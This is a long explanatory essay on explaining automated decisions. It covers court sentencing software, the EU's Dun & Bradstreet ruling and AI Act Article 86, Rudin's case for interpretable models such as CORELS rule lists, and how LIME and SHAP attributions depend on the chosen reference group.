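COMPAS predicts behaviour, and the judge decides how the prediction should affect the sentence. Courts in the Malaysian states of Sabah and Sarawak have tested software that recommends the sentence itself, which makes it much closer to Tegmark's robojudge. They began using it in February 2020, in drug possession and rape cases. A company owned by the Sarawak government built the system and trained it on sentences that judges in the two states passed between 2014 and 2019.

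Hamid Ismail, a defence lawyer in Sabah, objected when a court used the system to help sentence his client. He argued that Malaysia's code of criminal procedure made no provision for it and that its use was unconstitutional. The court used it anyway. The system's defenders argued, much as the Wisconsin justices did, that the software only advises the judge, who decides the sentence.

There is some evidence that the judges did decide for themselves. The Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think tank, reportedly found that judges had followed the recommendation in only about a third of the pilot cases it examined. Some gave shorter sentences because of mitigating circumstances, and others gave longer ones as a deterrent. A judge who departs from the recommendation has to find reasons of her own. A defendant whose judge simply accepts it is worse off, because the recommendation is based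 on a pattern in past sentences, which doesn't include the judges' reasons for them.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a ten-euro-a-month contract to a woman identified in court papers as CK. The company had used an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria that rated her as not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The firm went to court, claiming that trade secrecy entitled it to withhold anything further. It had already told CK that certain socio-demographic data about her had been "given equal weighting" in calculating her score. In October 2019 an Austrian federal court found this insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet added nothing, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling,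 decided that the firm had done enough. CK sued again, and this time the Viennese court referred questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025.

"Equal weighting" is a poor explanation. Suppose a firm rates a customer's age, sex and address from 0 to 100, takes the average and rejects anyone below 60. CK gets 70 for her age, 60 for her sex and 20 for her address, so her score is 50 and the firm rejects her. The phrase also describes how the firm would score a neighbour whose ratings average 75, whom it would accept. CK needs to know that her address got a 20, and that she would have passed with a 50.

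An expert appointed by the Viennese court thought CK should get roughly this kind of detail, including her data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. He also wanted the firm to list scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the explanation was true.

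There was good reason to want such a check. The information Dun & Bradstreet gave CK, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good, yet the assessment the phone company used had led it to refuse her a contract. Dun & Bradstreet may therefore have explained a different calculation from the one that led to the refusal.

The Court of Justice of the European Union based its answer on Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The judges read this as a right to an explanation. The firm must explain, concisely and in plain language, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to get the result. Dun & Bradstreet must also explain any difference between the assessment it described to CK and the one the phone company used.

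This right exists because the GDPR also lets people contest such decisions and give their own point of view, which the judges thought nobody could do properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. Providing a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Even a complex calculation has to be explained. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result, but they left that for the Viennese court to decide.

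This comes close to the tests of faithfulness and usefulness set out earlier. "Actually applied" rules out a plausible story about some other calculation, and the plain-language requirement rules out a printout of parameters. A firm can meet both requirements with a short scoring formula, but they may conflict for a deep network, since an accurate account may be too long to follow and a short one may leave out what drove the result. The judgment gives no method for resolving that conflict, and the firm can't use the conflict as a reason to withhold an explanation.

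The Court of Justice of the European Union also ruled that a firm must give the information to the data protection authority or the court if it thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or personal data about other people. That body then weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see. The judges held that the GDPR doesn't allow an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. A similar procedure in Wisconsin would at least have let the justices find out how COMPAS used gender.

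### Why this right mostly stops short of criminal courts

CK's right wouldn't have helped Loomis much in Vienna, because it applies only to decisions made solely by automated means, and a judge sentenced him. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, however, the same European court read this condition loosely, treating a credit score as an automated decision in its own right if the lender draws strongly on it. A European firm may therefore have to explain its score when somebody relies on it, whereas Wisconsin forbids judges to rely on the score and lets the formula stay secret.

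The larger obstacle is that the GDPR doesn't cover how the authorities that prosecute crimes and carry out sentences process personal data. Directive 2016/680 covers this instead. It bans decisions based solely on automated processing if they seriously affect someone, unless the law authorises them and provides safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention. It also gives people access to their data, but its article on access omits the phrase "the logic involved", on which CK's victory depended. The preamble mentions an explanation as one of the safeguards, but a preamble can't create a right on its own, and states may leave access to data in criminal case files to their national rules of procedure. A European defendant would therefore have to rely mostly on those rules, such as a judge's duty to give reasons.

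### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 fills part of this gap. Under *Article 86*, people can ask for an explanation when a deployer (an organisation that uses an AI system) bases a decision about them on the output of a high-risk system. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include employment, education, law enforcement and the administration of justice, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

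Unlike the right in CK's case, this one doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. A defendant could use it even if the court had only consulted a risk score, provided the tool counts as a high-risk system. *EU AI Act Article 86*, Agent Liability EU's guide for deployers, explains that the defendant would send the request to the court, not to the company that built the tool. The defendant could ask the court to explain the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision.

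This right would give a defendant more than Loomis got, because the court would have to explain what it did with the score, which might reveal that a judge had relied on it heavily. But the explanation could be less than CK got, since "the role of the AI system" needn't include how the software turned twelve arrests into an 8. The court may not know this anyway, because it depends on the provider's instructions. The right also has exceptions in EU or national law, and it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide for such an explanation, so CK would still have to use the GDPR.

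It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, together with most of the rules for high-risk systems. A few days before that date, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed those rules, which are in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. The European Union said the delay was needed because technical standards and the national authorities responsible for checking systems weren't ready. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which kept its date, and the Future of Privacy Forum gives 2 August 2026 as the day the Act became generally applicable, so the right now exists on paper.

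Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the legislators postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A deployer could argue that no system listed in Annex III is legally high-risk until December 2027. The affected person could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Annex III list, which the legislators did not postpone.

The amended Article 111(2) of the EU's AI Act looks like a bigger problem for the defendant. It applies the Act to operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems in service before the postponed date of December 2027 only if the systems' design changes significantly from that date onwards. Every system in use today was in service before then, so on a literal reading no deployer yet owes anyone an explanation under Article 86. A court might read the provision more generously, since the recitals include a promise to make compliance easier without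 reducing protection, but I wouldn't advise a defendant to count on that until a court does so.

Providers and deployers of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes. If RisCanvi counts as a high-risk AI system, prisoners in Catalonia may have to wait until then for it to comply.

### What the operator of a grid gets instead

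Article 86 exempts one item on the list, point 2 of Annex III, which covers safety components of critical infrastructure, including the electricity supply. If a learned controller switches off a power line and a neighbourhood loses power, the residents have no right to an explanation under this article, even if one of them depends on a ventilator at home. The GDPR probably won't help them either, because the controller acted on the state of the grid and not on data about them. The GDPR could apply if an automated system disconnects a household for unpaid bills, because that is a decision about a particular customer.

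Article 13 of the Act instead requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the deployers who operate them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it could cause harm and the measures for human oversight. Where applicable, they must also cover any features that help to explain the system's output.

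Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, notice when it behaves abnormally and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output in a particular case and stop the system safely. The article mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. It is meant to let operators reject an output before a decision is made, whereas a defendant gets, at best, an explanation afterwards.

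Both articles belong to the postponed part of Chapter III, so they don't apply to grid controllers before 2 December 2027. If a utility puts a controller into service before then, the articles apply only once its design changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by the 2030 deadline in any case. Engineers may retrain a learned controller many times without changing anything else, and it isn't clear whether new parameters alone count as a significant design change.

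The *Omnibus* also narrowed the European Union's definition of "safety component" to exclude systems used solely to optimise performance, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A utility might therefore describe its controller as a tool for reducing transmission losses. If the controller can open lines on a heavily loaded grid, the exclusion probably shouldn't apply, because a mistake could cause a blackout. If it did apply, the operator would lose the protection of Articles 13 and 14, and residents would gain nothing from Article 86, which covers only high-risk systems.

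Even where they apply, Articles 13 and 14 don't clearly entitle an operator to a reason for each recommendation. She must be able to interpret a recommendation such as "open line 12" and to reject it. A provider could argue that good instructions, honest accuracy figures and a stop button meet this requirement, even if nobody can say why the controller chose line 12. Article 13 makes that argument easier because it requires a description of the controller's means of explaining its output only "where applicable", and a provider whose controller has no such means has little to describe.

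## Could a model simple enough to read replace the opaque one?

Most of these legal duties require an organisation to explain a model it has already chosen. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that courts, hospitals and lenders should choose interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation, so the calculation can serve as the explanation.

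### Why explaining an opaque model may not be enough

Suppose a court uses a deep network to predict rearrest and a simpler model to explain the network. If the simpler model always matched the network, the court could stop using the network. It needs both only because they sometimes disagree, so the explanation must be wrong about some defendants. If the two models agree 90 percent of the time, the explanation is wrong for one defendant in ten.

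A court can see when the explanatory model and the original model give different outputs, but not when they agree for different reasons, which Rudin considers the more important problem. Most recidivism models use age and criminal history but not race. Since race is correlated with both in the American data, an explanatory model could reproduce most of their predictions with the rule that police will rearrest a man because he is black. That explanation would be false, because the original models don't use race.

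This argument works against explanations that imitate the whole model. But a statement about one output can be exactly true even if it leaves out nearly everything else about the model. An example is the statement that a defendant's score would have been 5 with one fewer conviction.

People usually accept opaque models because they expect them to be more accurate. Rudin calls this trade-off a myth for structured data (tables of meaningful facts such as age and number of convictions). She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from inspection reports, repair tickets and cable accounts that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most one percent. Her team gained much more by reading the models to find and fix mistakes in the data, and its most accurate models were simple. In 2018, the credit-scoring company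 FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's team instead entered an interpretable model, which won a prize, and she reports that the interpretable models performed as well as the opaque ones.

Rudin explains this by predictive multiplicity, the existence of many nearly equal models, which also makes individual predictions arbitrary. If thousands of different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is probably short enough to read. Singh and Castillo's 78 scoring models for Catalan prisoners, published in 2026, fit this theory, since all are short and similarly accurate. But this is only an argument that a readable model is likely, not a guarantee that one exists for any particular problem.

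Rudin writes that she has never come across a high-stakes problem that needed a black box. She advocates for interpretable models and helped build several of the models she cites, but other researchers have reached similar results in predicting rearrest.

### Predicting rearrest from two facts

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, compared COMPAS with people who had little or no expertise in criminal justice. They recruited 400 volunteers online. According to Science News' *Are computers better than people at predicting who will commit another crime?*, they split the volunteers into groups of 20, and each group read short descriptions of 50 defendants. The descriptions, drawn from the Broward County records, included facts such as sex, age, current charge and past offences. The volunteers guessed whether each defendant would reoffend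 within two years and learned after each guess whether it was right.

Individual guesses were right 62 percent of the time. Pooling each group's guesses raised accuracy to 67 percent, compared with 65.2 percent for COMPAS, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Court software no better than Mechanical Turk at predicting repeat crime*. Dressel and Farid also fitted a simple linear model that used only age and number of previous convictions, and it did about as well as COMPAS with its 137 inputs.

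The company behind COMPAS replied that the study confirmed its product's validity. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo Australia, it said COMPAS met a common standard for risk tools, an AUC of 0.70. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. The company may well be right, but a tool can meet this standard and still add nothing to a prediction based on age and past convictions.

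The result about volunteers depended on the conditions of the experiment. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated it with 645 participants and got similar numbers under the original conditions. They then asked about violent crime, for which only 11 percent of the defendants had a new arrest. COMPAS was right 89 percent of the time. The participants were right 83 percent of the time with feedback but only 60 percent without it, because they kept overestimating the risk. Predicting no new arrest for every defendant would also have been right 89 percent of the time.

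A better test is to rank people by risk and see how many reoffenders are in the top half. Lin and colleagues did this with a southwestern state's records, which listed fifteen facts about each person, including employment and substance use. The half that participants ranked as riskiest contained 58 percent of the reoffenders. A commercial checklist reached 74 percent, and Lin and colleagues' own logistic regression reached 80 percent.

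Untrained people probably can't replace risk scores in realistic conditions, but a simple published model might. The two-fact model isn't always the best choice, because the regression ranked people better when it had more facts. Even with fifteen inputs, the regression is a formula that a defendant's expert could check by hand.

### A rule list that fits on a card

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, removed even the arithmetic. Their algorithm, CORELS, searches for a list $f$ of if-then rules that minimises

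$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)\neq y_i]+\lambda\cdot\text{size}(f)$$

The sum gives the share of past cases that the list gets wrong, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each additional rule. Angelino and colleagues mostly set $\lambda$ at 0.005 for the Broward records, so a new rule had to reduce the error by at least half a percentage point, which is about 31 of the 6,217 people in each training set.

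The search is hard because there are so many possible lists. With 122 candidate conditions, there are already about 25 billion ways to put five different ones in order. CORELS builds lists from the top down and calculates the lowest error that any completion of a partial list could have. If that is worse than the best full list so far, it discards every list that begins the same way. Once nothing remains to try, the program has proved that no list of this type scores better on the training data. This is one of the lists it found:

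1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On average, rule lists of this kind made correct predictions for about 66.5 percent of the people held back for testing, compared with 66.0 percent for COMPAS when a medium or high score counts as a prediction of arrest. None of eight other methods, including random forests and logistic regression, did better by a statistically significant margin. None of these methods is very accurate, since predicting "no" for everyone would have been right about 54 percent of the time. The rule list also gives only a yes or a no, whereas COMPAS sorts people into ten levels. But a court that uses COMPAS to predict new arrests in Broward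 County seems to gain no accuracy by accepting its secrecy.

### A man of 22 with three prior offences

Imagine a defendant who is 22 and has three prior offences. The rule for men aged 18 to 20 doesn't apply to him. The rule for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three priors does, so the list predicts arrest. He can also work out what it would predict if the facts were different:

| Person | Rule that applies | Prediction |
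|---|---|---|
| The defendant, 22, three priors | Aged 21 to 23, two or three priors | Arrest |
| The same man with one prior struck out | Aged 21 to 23, two or three priors | Arrest |
| The same man with two priors struck out | None | No arrest |
| The same man at 24, three priors | None | No arrest |
| A man of 20 with no priors | Male, aged 18 to 20 | Arrest |
| A woman of 22 with three priors | Aged 21 to 23, two or three priors | Arrest |
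| A woman of 20 with three priors | None | No arrest |

If the file contains another man's convictions, he knows that removing one won't help but removing two will. Glenn Rodríguez, a real prisoner, was in a worse position. He noticed a mistake on his COMPAS form only after the parole board had turned him down (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018, *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*). He couldn't get the decision changed because he had no way to show that the mistake had affected his score.

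The defendant's lawyer can also challenge the rules. The list predicts arrest for a woman of 22 with three priors but not for a woman of 20 with the same record, which is odd because younger people are generally rearrested more often. Perhaps the records included too few such women to justify adding another rule. A deep network could easily contain a similar quirk without anyone noticing.

She might also ask why the court chose this list. Angelino and colleagues trained CORELS ten times, each time holding back a different tenth of the records, and got slightly different lists. For a man of 24 with three priors, seven of the lists predict no arrest and three predict arrest. All ten predict arrest for the defendant at 22, so he can't object to the choice among them, but the older man could. Rudin sees the abundance of good models as a chance to pick a readable one, but the choice among readable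 models can still be arbitrary.

The defendant's strongest objection is that he would get the opposite prediction if he were 24 with the same record. Rudin also prints a points system from another algorithm, RiskSLIM, which estimates the chance of arrest within three years of release. He would get one point for having at least two prior arrests and another for being between 18 and 24, for an estimated risk of 73.1 percent. Without the point for his age, the estimate would be 50 percent.

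He can read all of this without learning why a court should hold him longer for being 22. He didn't choose his age, and judges often treat youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. The list's rule for men of 20 is even harsher, since it predicts arrest for all of them, including those with no record. A court could defend using age on the grounds that it helps predict rearrest, but it would need a separate argument for why a better prediction justifies more time in jail. Angelino and colleagues warn that their lists are unsuitable for making policy, partly because they don't account for the consequences of wrong predictions.

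### What COMPAS seems to do with age and race

According to its documentation, COMPAS calculates a raw score by adding up weighted numbers for the defendant's age, age at first arrest and several groups of questions. Rudin and colleagues tested this on the Broward records by looking for people with no known criminal history whose first arrest was the current one. These people should have the lowest possible scores for their age, so their scores should differ only because of age. If the documentation were right, their scores would decrease in a straight line as age rises.

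The scores formed a curve instead. Rudin and colleagues fitted it using data from about 100 people and estimated that the general score falls by 0.56 between the ages of 20 and 30, but by only 0.21 between 55 and 65. They couldn't reconstruct much else, partly because they didn't have the answers to the questions about work, education and drugs. After they subtracted the effect of age, their criminal-history data explained surprisingly little of the remaining variation in scores, although Northpointe's guide gives criminal history a large role. The guide may be misleading, the researchers' records may be flawed, or some of the scores may be wrong, and an outsider can't tell which.

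Wrong scores are quite plausible. One man in the file had 40 prior charges, including armed robbery, and the lowest possible score for violence. If a clerk makes a mistake in one percent of entries, a form with 137 entries has a 75 percent chance of containing at least one mistake. For a rule list that needs only age, sex and priors, the chance is 3 percent.

The reconstruction is also relevant to ProPublica's claim of racial bias. ProPublica found a higher rate of false alarms for black defendants. It also found, as *Algorithmic fairness* recounts, that COMPAS gave low ratings to white reoffenders almost twice as often as to black reoffenders. Northpointe replied that a given score meant about the same chance of rearrest for both groups. Both claims can be true if the groups have different rearrest rates.

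ProPublica also cited its twelve-number model, in which being black raised the chance of a higher score even after accounting for age and record. Rudin and colleagues think ProPublica drew the wrong conclusion because its model assumed a straight-line effect of age. The model actually uses three age bands, but they are so wide that a man of 26 and a man of 44 count as the same age, which causes a similar problem. Rudin and colleagues also found that they could predict COMPAS scores almost as well without race as with it. They conclude that, given age and criminal history, COMPAS depends at most weakly on race, although they admit that only its makers could confirm this.

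To show how age could produce unequal errors, Rudin and colleagues tried a model that predicts arrest for everyone aged 24 or under. Its false-positive rate was about ten percentage points higher for black defendants than for white defendants, whose median ages were 27 and 33 respectively. The gap for COMPAS was larger. They think this also undermines ProPublica's comparison of error rates, because it doesn't adjust for age or criminal record. But the error rates are still correct, and whether to adjust them is a question about fairness that seeing the COMPAS formula wouldn't settle. With the age-only model, people could at least argue about that question directly.

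### Turning a trained network into a formula or a program

Rudin's method builds a readable model from the data. Tegmark has promoted a different approach, which he calls "intelligible intelligence". A neural network first learns the task, because networks are good at finding patterns. Researchers then translate what it has learned into a formula or program that people can read. If the translation matches the network exactly, it can replace the network, so Rudin's objection to explanations no longer applies.

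One tool for this is symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of inputs and outputs. Suppose a network has learned how far a stone falls in a given time. The search might test $d=ct$, which gives large errors, and then $d=ct^2$, which gives almost none. Symbolic regression works best with few variables, because the number of possible formulas grows very quickly with their length.

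*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a system that extracts whole programs from recurrent networks. These networks read their input one item at a time and store information from earlier items in a list of numbers. For example, a network that adds two binary numbers digit by digit only has to store whether it is carrying a 1. If its stored numbers cluster around two values, MIPS can label them 0 and 1 and record what the network does for each of the eight possible combinations of two digits and a carry. Symbolic regression then replaces this table with a short rule. With digits $a$ and $b$ and carry $c$, the network outputs a 1 if $a+b+c$ is odd and carries a 1 if the sum is at least 2. MIPS then turns the rule into Python code.

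Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 small algorithmic tasks that such networks can learn. It produced a working program for 32 of them. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, solved 30 when it wrote programs directly, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 didn't. The comparison is out of date, because language models have become much better at programming since then. It also doesn't quite measure explanation, since a program that GPT-4 writes may solve the task without showing how the network solves it. MIPS's failures are more relevant here, because they mean that about half of these small networks had learned something it couldn't translate.

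Another approach is to design the network so that people can read it more easily after training. In a Kolmogorov-Arnold network, or KAN, each connection has a curve that turns one number into another, and each unit adds up its inputs. The network learns the shapes of the curves. A theorem guarantees that sums and one-variable functions can represent any continuous function on a bounded region. For example, the network can multiply using only sums and squares, since $xy=\tfrac14\big[(x+y)^2-(x-y)^2\big]$. After training, a researcher can look at each curve and replace it with a familiar function, such as a square or a sine, if one fits.

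*An Interpretable AI Framework to Disentangle Self-Interacting and Cold Dark Matter* (2025) describes such a network for distinguishing two theories of dark matter in galaxy clusters. The formulas that replaced its active units each explained more than 99 percent of the variation in the unit's output. The formulas therefore match the network closely, but the network may still have learned a strange way to get the right answers. *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) gives an example in which a standard KAN learned to reproduce $\sin(x)/x$ accurately, but split it into curves that had nothing to do with a sine or a division. A modified version, which could choose from a set of familiar functions during training, found the right formula.

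These methods have worked on networks that learned one compact algorithm, formula or scientific classification. Engineers have also distilled a decision tree from a learned grid controller. All of these systems are far smaller than a language model with billions of parameters, which may not contain a short formula. Even a perfect translation would do little to help the 22-year-old man if the formula penalised him for his age.

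### Images, text and power grids

Rudin's case is weakest when the data don't come as a table of meaningful facts. A rule list about single pixels would be useless, because a pixel means nothing by itself. She answers that each field needs its own definition of what counts as readable. People explain how they recognised a bird by pointing to its head or throat, so Rudin and her collaborators built an image network that works in a similar way. It compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head of a typical clay-coloured sparrow, and adds up the similarities to choose a species. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were adapted from. But the network also learns how to measure similarity, so a user can see that it matched two heads without seeing why it scored them as similar.

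Text raises the same problem. In the New York project, Rudin's team turned written repair tickets into inputs for a simple model. A court could do the same with a presentence report by recording, for instance, whether it mentions a drinking problem. If a clerk recorded this, the defendant could check it against the report. He could also dispute a fact recorded by a language model, but the process would still have an opaque step, only at an earlier stage. Writing the report is a different task, and nobody has a rule list that could do it.

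Controlling a power grid is harder than predicting which parts of it will fail, so the New York results don't transfer easily. A failure model assigns a risk to each cable or manhole, but a controller has to choose among combinations of actions and consider how one switch affects the next. With just 20 lines that can each be open or closed, there are more than a million combinations. Engineers can still impose readable limits on such a controller, such as a ban on any action that would overload a line. Rudin would count this as a partial form of interpretability, but the operator learns only which actions are forbidden, not why the controller prefers one permitted action to another.

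### Gaming and trade secrets

Some people defend secrecy because they think defendants or borrowers would game a published model. Rudin replies that a well-designed model should reward only real improvement. For example, a lender should be pleased if a borrower raises her credit score by paying off her debts. This argument is weaker for a questionnaire. The COMPAS questionnaire includes a question about how hard it is to find a job that pays more than the minimum wage, and a defendant who knew the weight of this question could lie. The rule list is safer to publish because it uses age and past offences, which a defendant can do little to change.

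Companies also have less reason to develop models that they can't keep secret. Rudin accepts that this is a serious obstacle, since nobody can charge much for a four-line model that a judge could memorise. She suggests paying developers a lump sum and releasing the model to the public, and she expects universities and charities to do some of the work for free, as they already have for models that predict rearrest.

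Cynthia Rudin proposes a law that would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how well interpretable models do on the same task. The ban would cause arguments over what counts as equal, because a company could always claim that its product is half a percentage point better. The reporting rule avoids this, and it would have helped the Wisconsin justices in 2016. They knew that COMPAS was secret, but nobody had told them how well a judge could do with just a defendant's age and record.

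## Can a score for each input show why a model decided?

Some organisations will keep an opaque model anyway, because a readable one performs worse or because nobody makes them look for one. They can compute a feature attribution, a post-hoc explanation that gives each input a share of the credit for one output. A defendant might learn that his age added 0.15 to his estimated risk of rearrest and his record added 0.20. The two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, work only by running the model on many cases, so an expert could apply them to a secret risk tool without seeing its formula if the company let her submit cases.

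### Fitting a straight line near one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. A model may be too complicated to describe as a whole, but its behaviour close to one case may be simple, much as a small piece of a curve looks straight. LIME works in four steps:

1. Make many variations of the case by removing or changing some of its facts at random.
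2. Run the model on each variation and record the output.
3. Give each variation a weight, which is larger the closer it is to the original case.
4. Fit a linear formula to the recorded outputs, using only a few of the inputs.

Write $f$ for the model, $g$ for the linear formula and $\pi(z)$ for the weight of variation $z$. LIME looks for the $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z}\pi(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2$$

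while using at most $K$ inputs, where the user chooses $K$. The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation. With 5,000 variations, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop.

The line only has to match the model near this defendant, so it can fit badly for other people without misleading him. But if the model's output changes abruptly among people very similar to him, no straight line will fit. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the user can measure the fit and report it with the explanation. Because the variations are random, two runs on the same defendant can also produce different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this random sampling as a source of uncertainty that users shouldn't overlook.

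### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

LIME's users also have to choose how quickly the weights shrink with distance, and no choice is obviously right. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed a method called SHAP that derives the shares from stated principles instead. It uses Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide a group's earnings among its members. In SHAP, the inputs are the members, and the earnings are the difference between the model's output for this person and its average output.

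Let $v(S)$ be the model's average output when we know only the facts in the set $S$. With $n$ inputs in total, the share of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\,\not\ni\, i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The bracket measures how much the average changes when we learn fact $i$ after the facts in $S$. The fraction in front is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the facts in $S$ come before $i$. So the formula averages the change from learning fact $i$ across every possible order of revealing the facts one at a time.

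Lundberg and Lee consider all methods that explain an output as a base value plus one share per input. They prove that only Shapley values have these three properties:

- **Local accuracy:** the base value and the shares add up exactly to the model's output.
- **Missingness:** an input that is absent from the case gets no credit.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its share doesn't fall.

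In this example, which uses invented numbers, a court scores the 22-year-old man with three prior offences using an opaque model with two inputs, age and priors. The average risk among all defendants is 0.40. It is 0.50 if we know only his age, 0.55 if we know only his priors, and 0.75 if we know both. We also assume that age and priors are unrelated in this population.

| Order of learning the facts | Age adds | Priors add |
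|---|---|---|
| Age first | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Priors first | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Average (the Shapley share) | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The shares add up to 0.35, the difference between his 0.75 and the average of 0.40. Age alone raises the average by 0.10 and priors alone by 0.15, so the remaining 0.10 comes from the combination of youth and a record. The Shapley formula splits that 0.10 equally between the two inputs, which is a reasonable convention, but the defendant can't see from the shares that the model treats the combination as especially dangerous.

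LIME gives a slightly different answer for the same four numbers. If each variation's weight is halved for every fact removed, the best-fitting line gives age 0.17 and priors 0.22, and it puts the defendant's risk at 0.74, while the model's output is 0.75. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP also fits a line, but it chooses the weights so that the line must match both the average output and the output for the defendant. It gives age 0.15 and priors 0.20.

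Two inputs require four averages, and each additional input doubles the number. The exact calculation for the 137 inputs of COMPAS would need about $10^{41}$ averages. Software therefore usually estimates the values from a sample of the combinations, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that KernelSHAP can violate consistency when the sample is finite. A defendant may well receive one of these estimates, which the proof for exact values does not cover.

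### Choosing whom to compare the defendant with

The average of 0.40 came from all defendants. If the court instead compares the man with other 22-year-olds, the average is 0.50 and his age adds nothing, so age gets 0 and priors get 0.25. If it compares him with people who also have three priors, priors get 0 and age gets the whole difference from the average.

| Reference group | Average risk | Share for age | Share for priors |
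|---|---|---|---|
| All defendants | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 22-year-olds | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Defendants with three priors | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0 |

The model, the man and his risk of 0.75 are the same in every row, but the stated reason changes. A court that didn't want to admit to penalising youth could choose 22-year-olds as the reference group, the set of cases with which it compares him, and accurately report that his age contributed nothing. His lawyer would presumably prefer the last row. Every row is accurate, because each explains the gap between his risk and that of a different reference group. It is therefore worrying that, according to an expert who testified in the Loomis case, the sentencing court didn't know which state's population COMPAS had compared Loomis with.

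The same thing happens with real data. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, trained a model on loans from the company Lending Club and explained why it had given a high-income applicant a 28 percent chance of default, high enough for a rejection. Compared with all applicants, his credit score, income and debt ratio each got a share of 0.00. Compared only with accepted applicants, they got 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of accounts he had recently opened got the largest share both times, but only the second comparison showed that the other three facts had counted against him.

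Averaging over a reference group can also hide an important input. In a model that predicts bicycle rentals, Merrick and Taly found that the time of day got credit for only 3 of a predicted 210 rentals. But when they compared the prediction with one other hour in the data at a time, the time of day mattered more than any other input in over 60 percent of the comparisons. It raised the prediction in some and lowered it in others, and these effects nearly cancelled out. A defendant's age could similarly raise his risk score compared with 40-year-olds, lower it compared with 18-year-olds, and get almost no credit on average.

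### When the inputs are related

Age and priors were unrelated in the invented population, but they are related in real records because older people have had more time to collect convictions. We therefore also have to choose how to fill in the facts that $v(S)$ treats as unknown. The conditional version averages over people who share the known facts. The marginal version keeps the known facts fixed and takes the unknown ones from anyone in the reference group.

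Merrick and Taly show how much this can matter with an invented moving company whose model recommends every man and no woman. In the company's data, 10 percent of applicants are women who can't lift well, 40 percent are men who can't lift well and 50 percent are men who can. A man who can lift well gets a recommendation of 1, compared with an average of 0.9. The marginal version attributes the whole 0.1 difference to his sex. The conditional version attributes 0.05 to his sex and 0.05 to his lifting ability, even though the model ignores lifting. It does this because every good lifter in the data is a man, so knowing that an applicant can lift well reveals his sex. Similarly, if a risk score used only race, a conditional explanation could give part of the credit to the defendant's neighbourhood.

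The marginal version avoids this mistake, but it often has to run the model on people who can't exist, such as an 18-year-old whose first arrest was at 30. The model's outputs for such people affect the shares even though they give no information about real defendants. The conditional version has trouble with rare combinations of facts because there may be few real people to average over. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) shows that this version is highly sensitive to sparse data.

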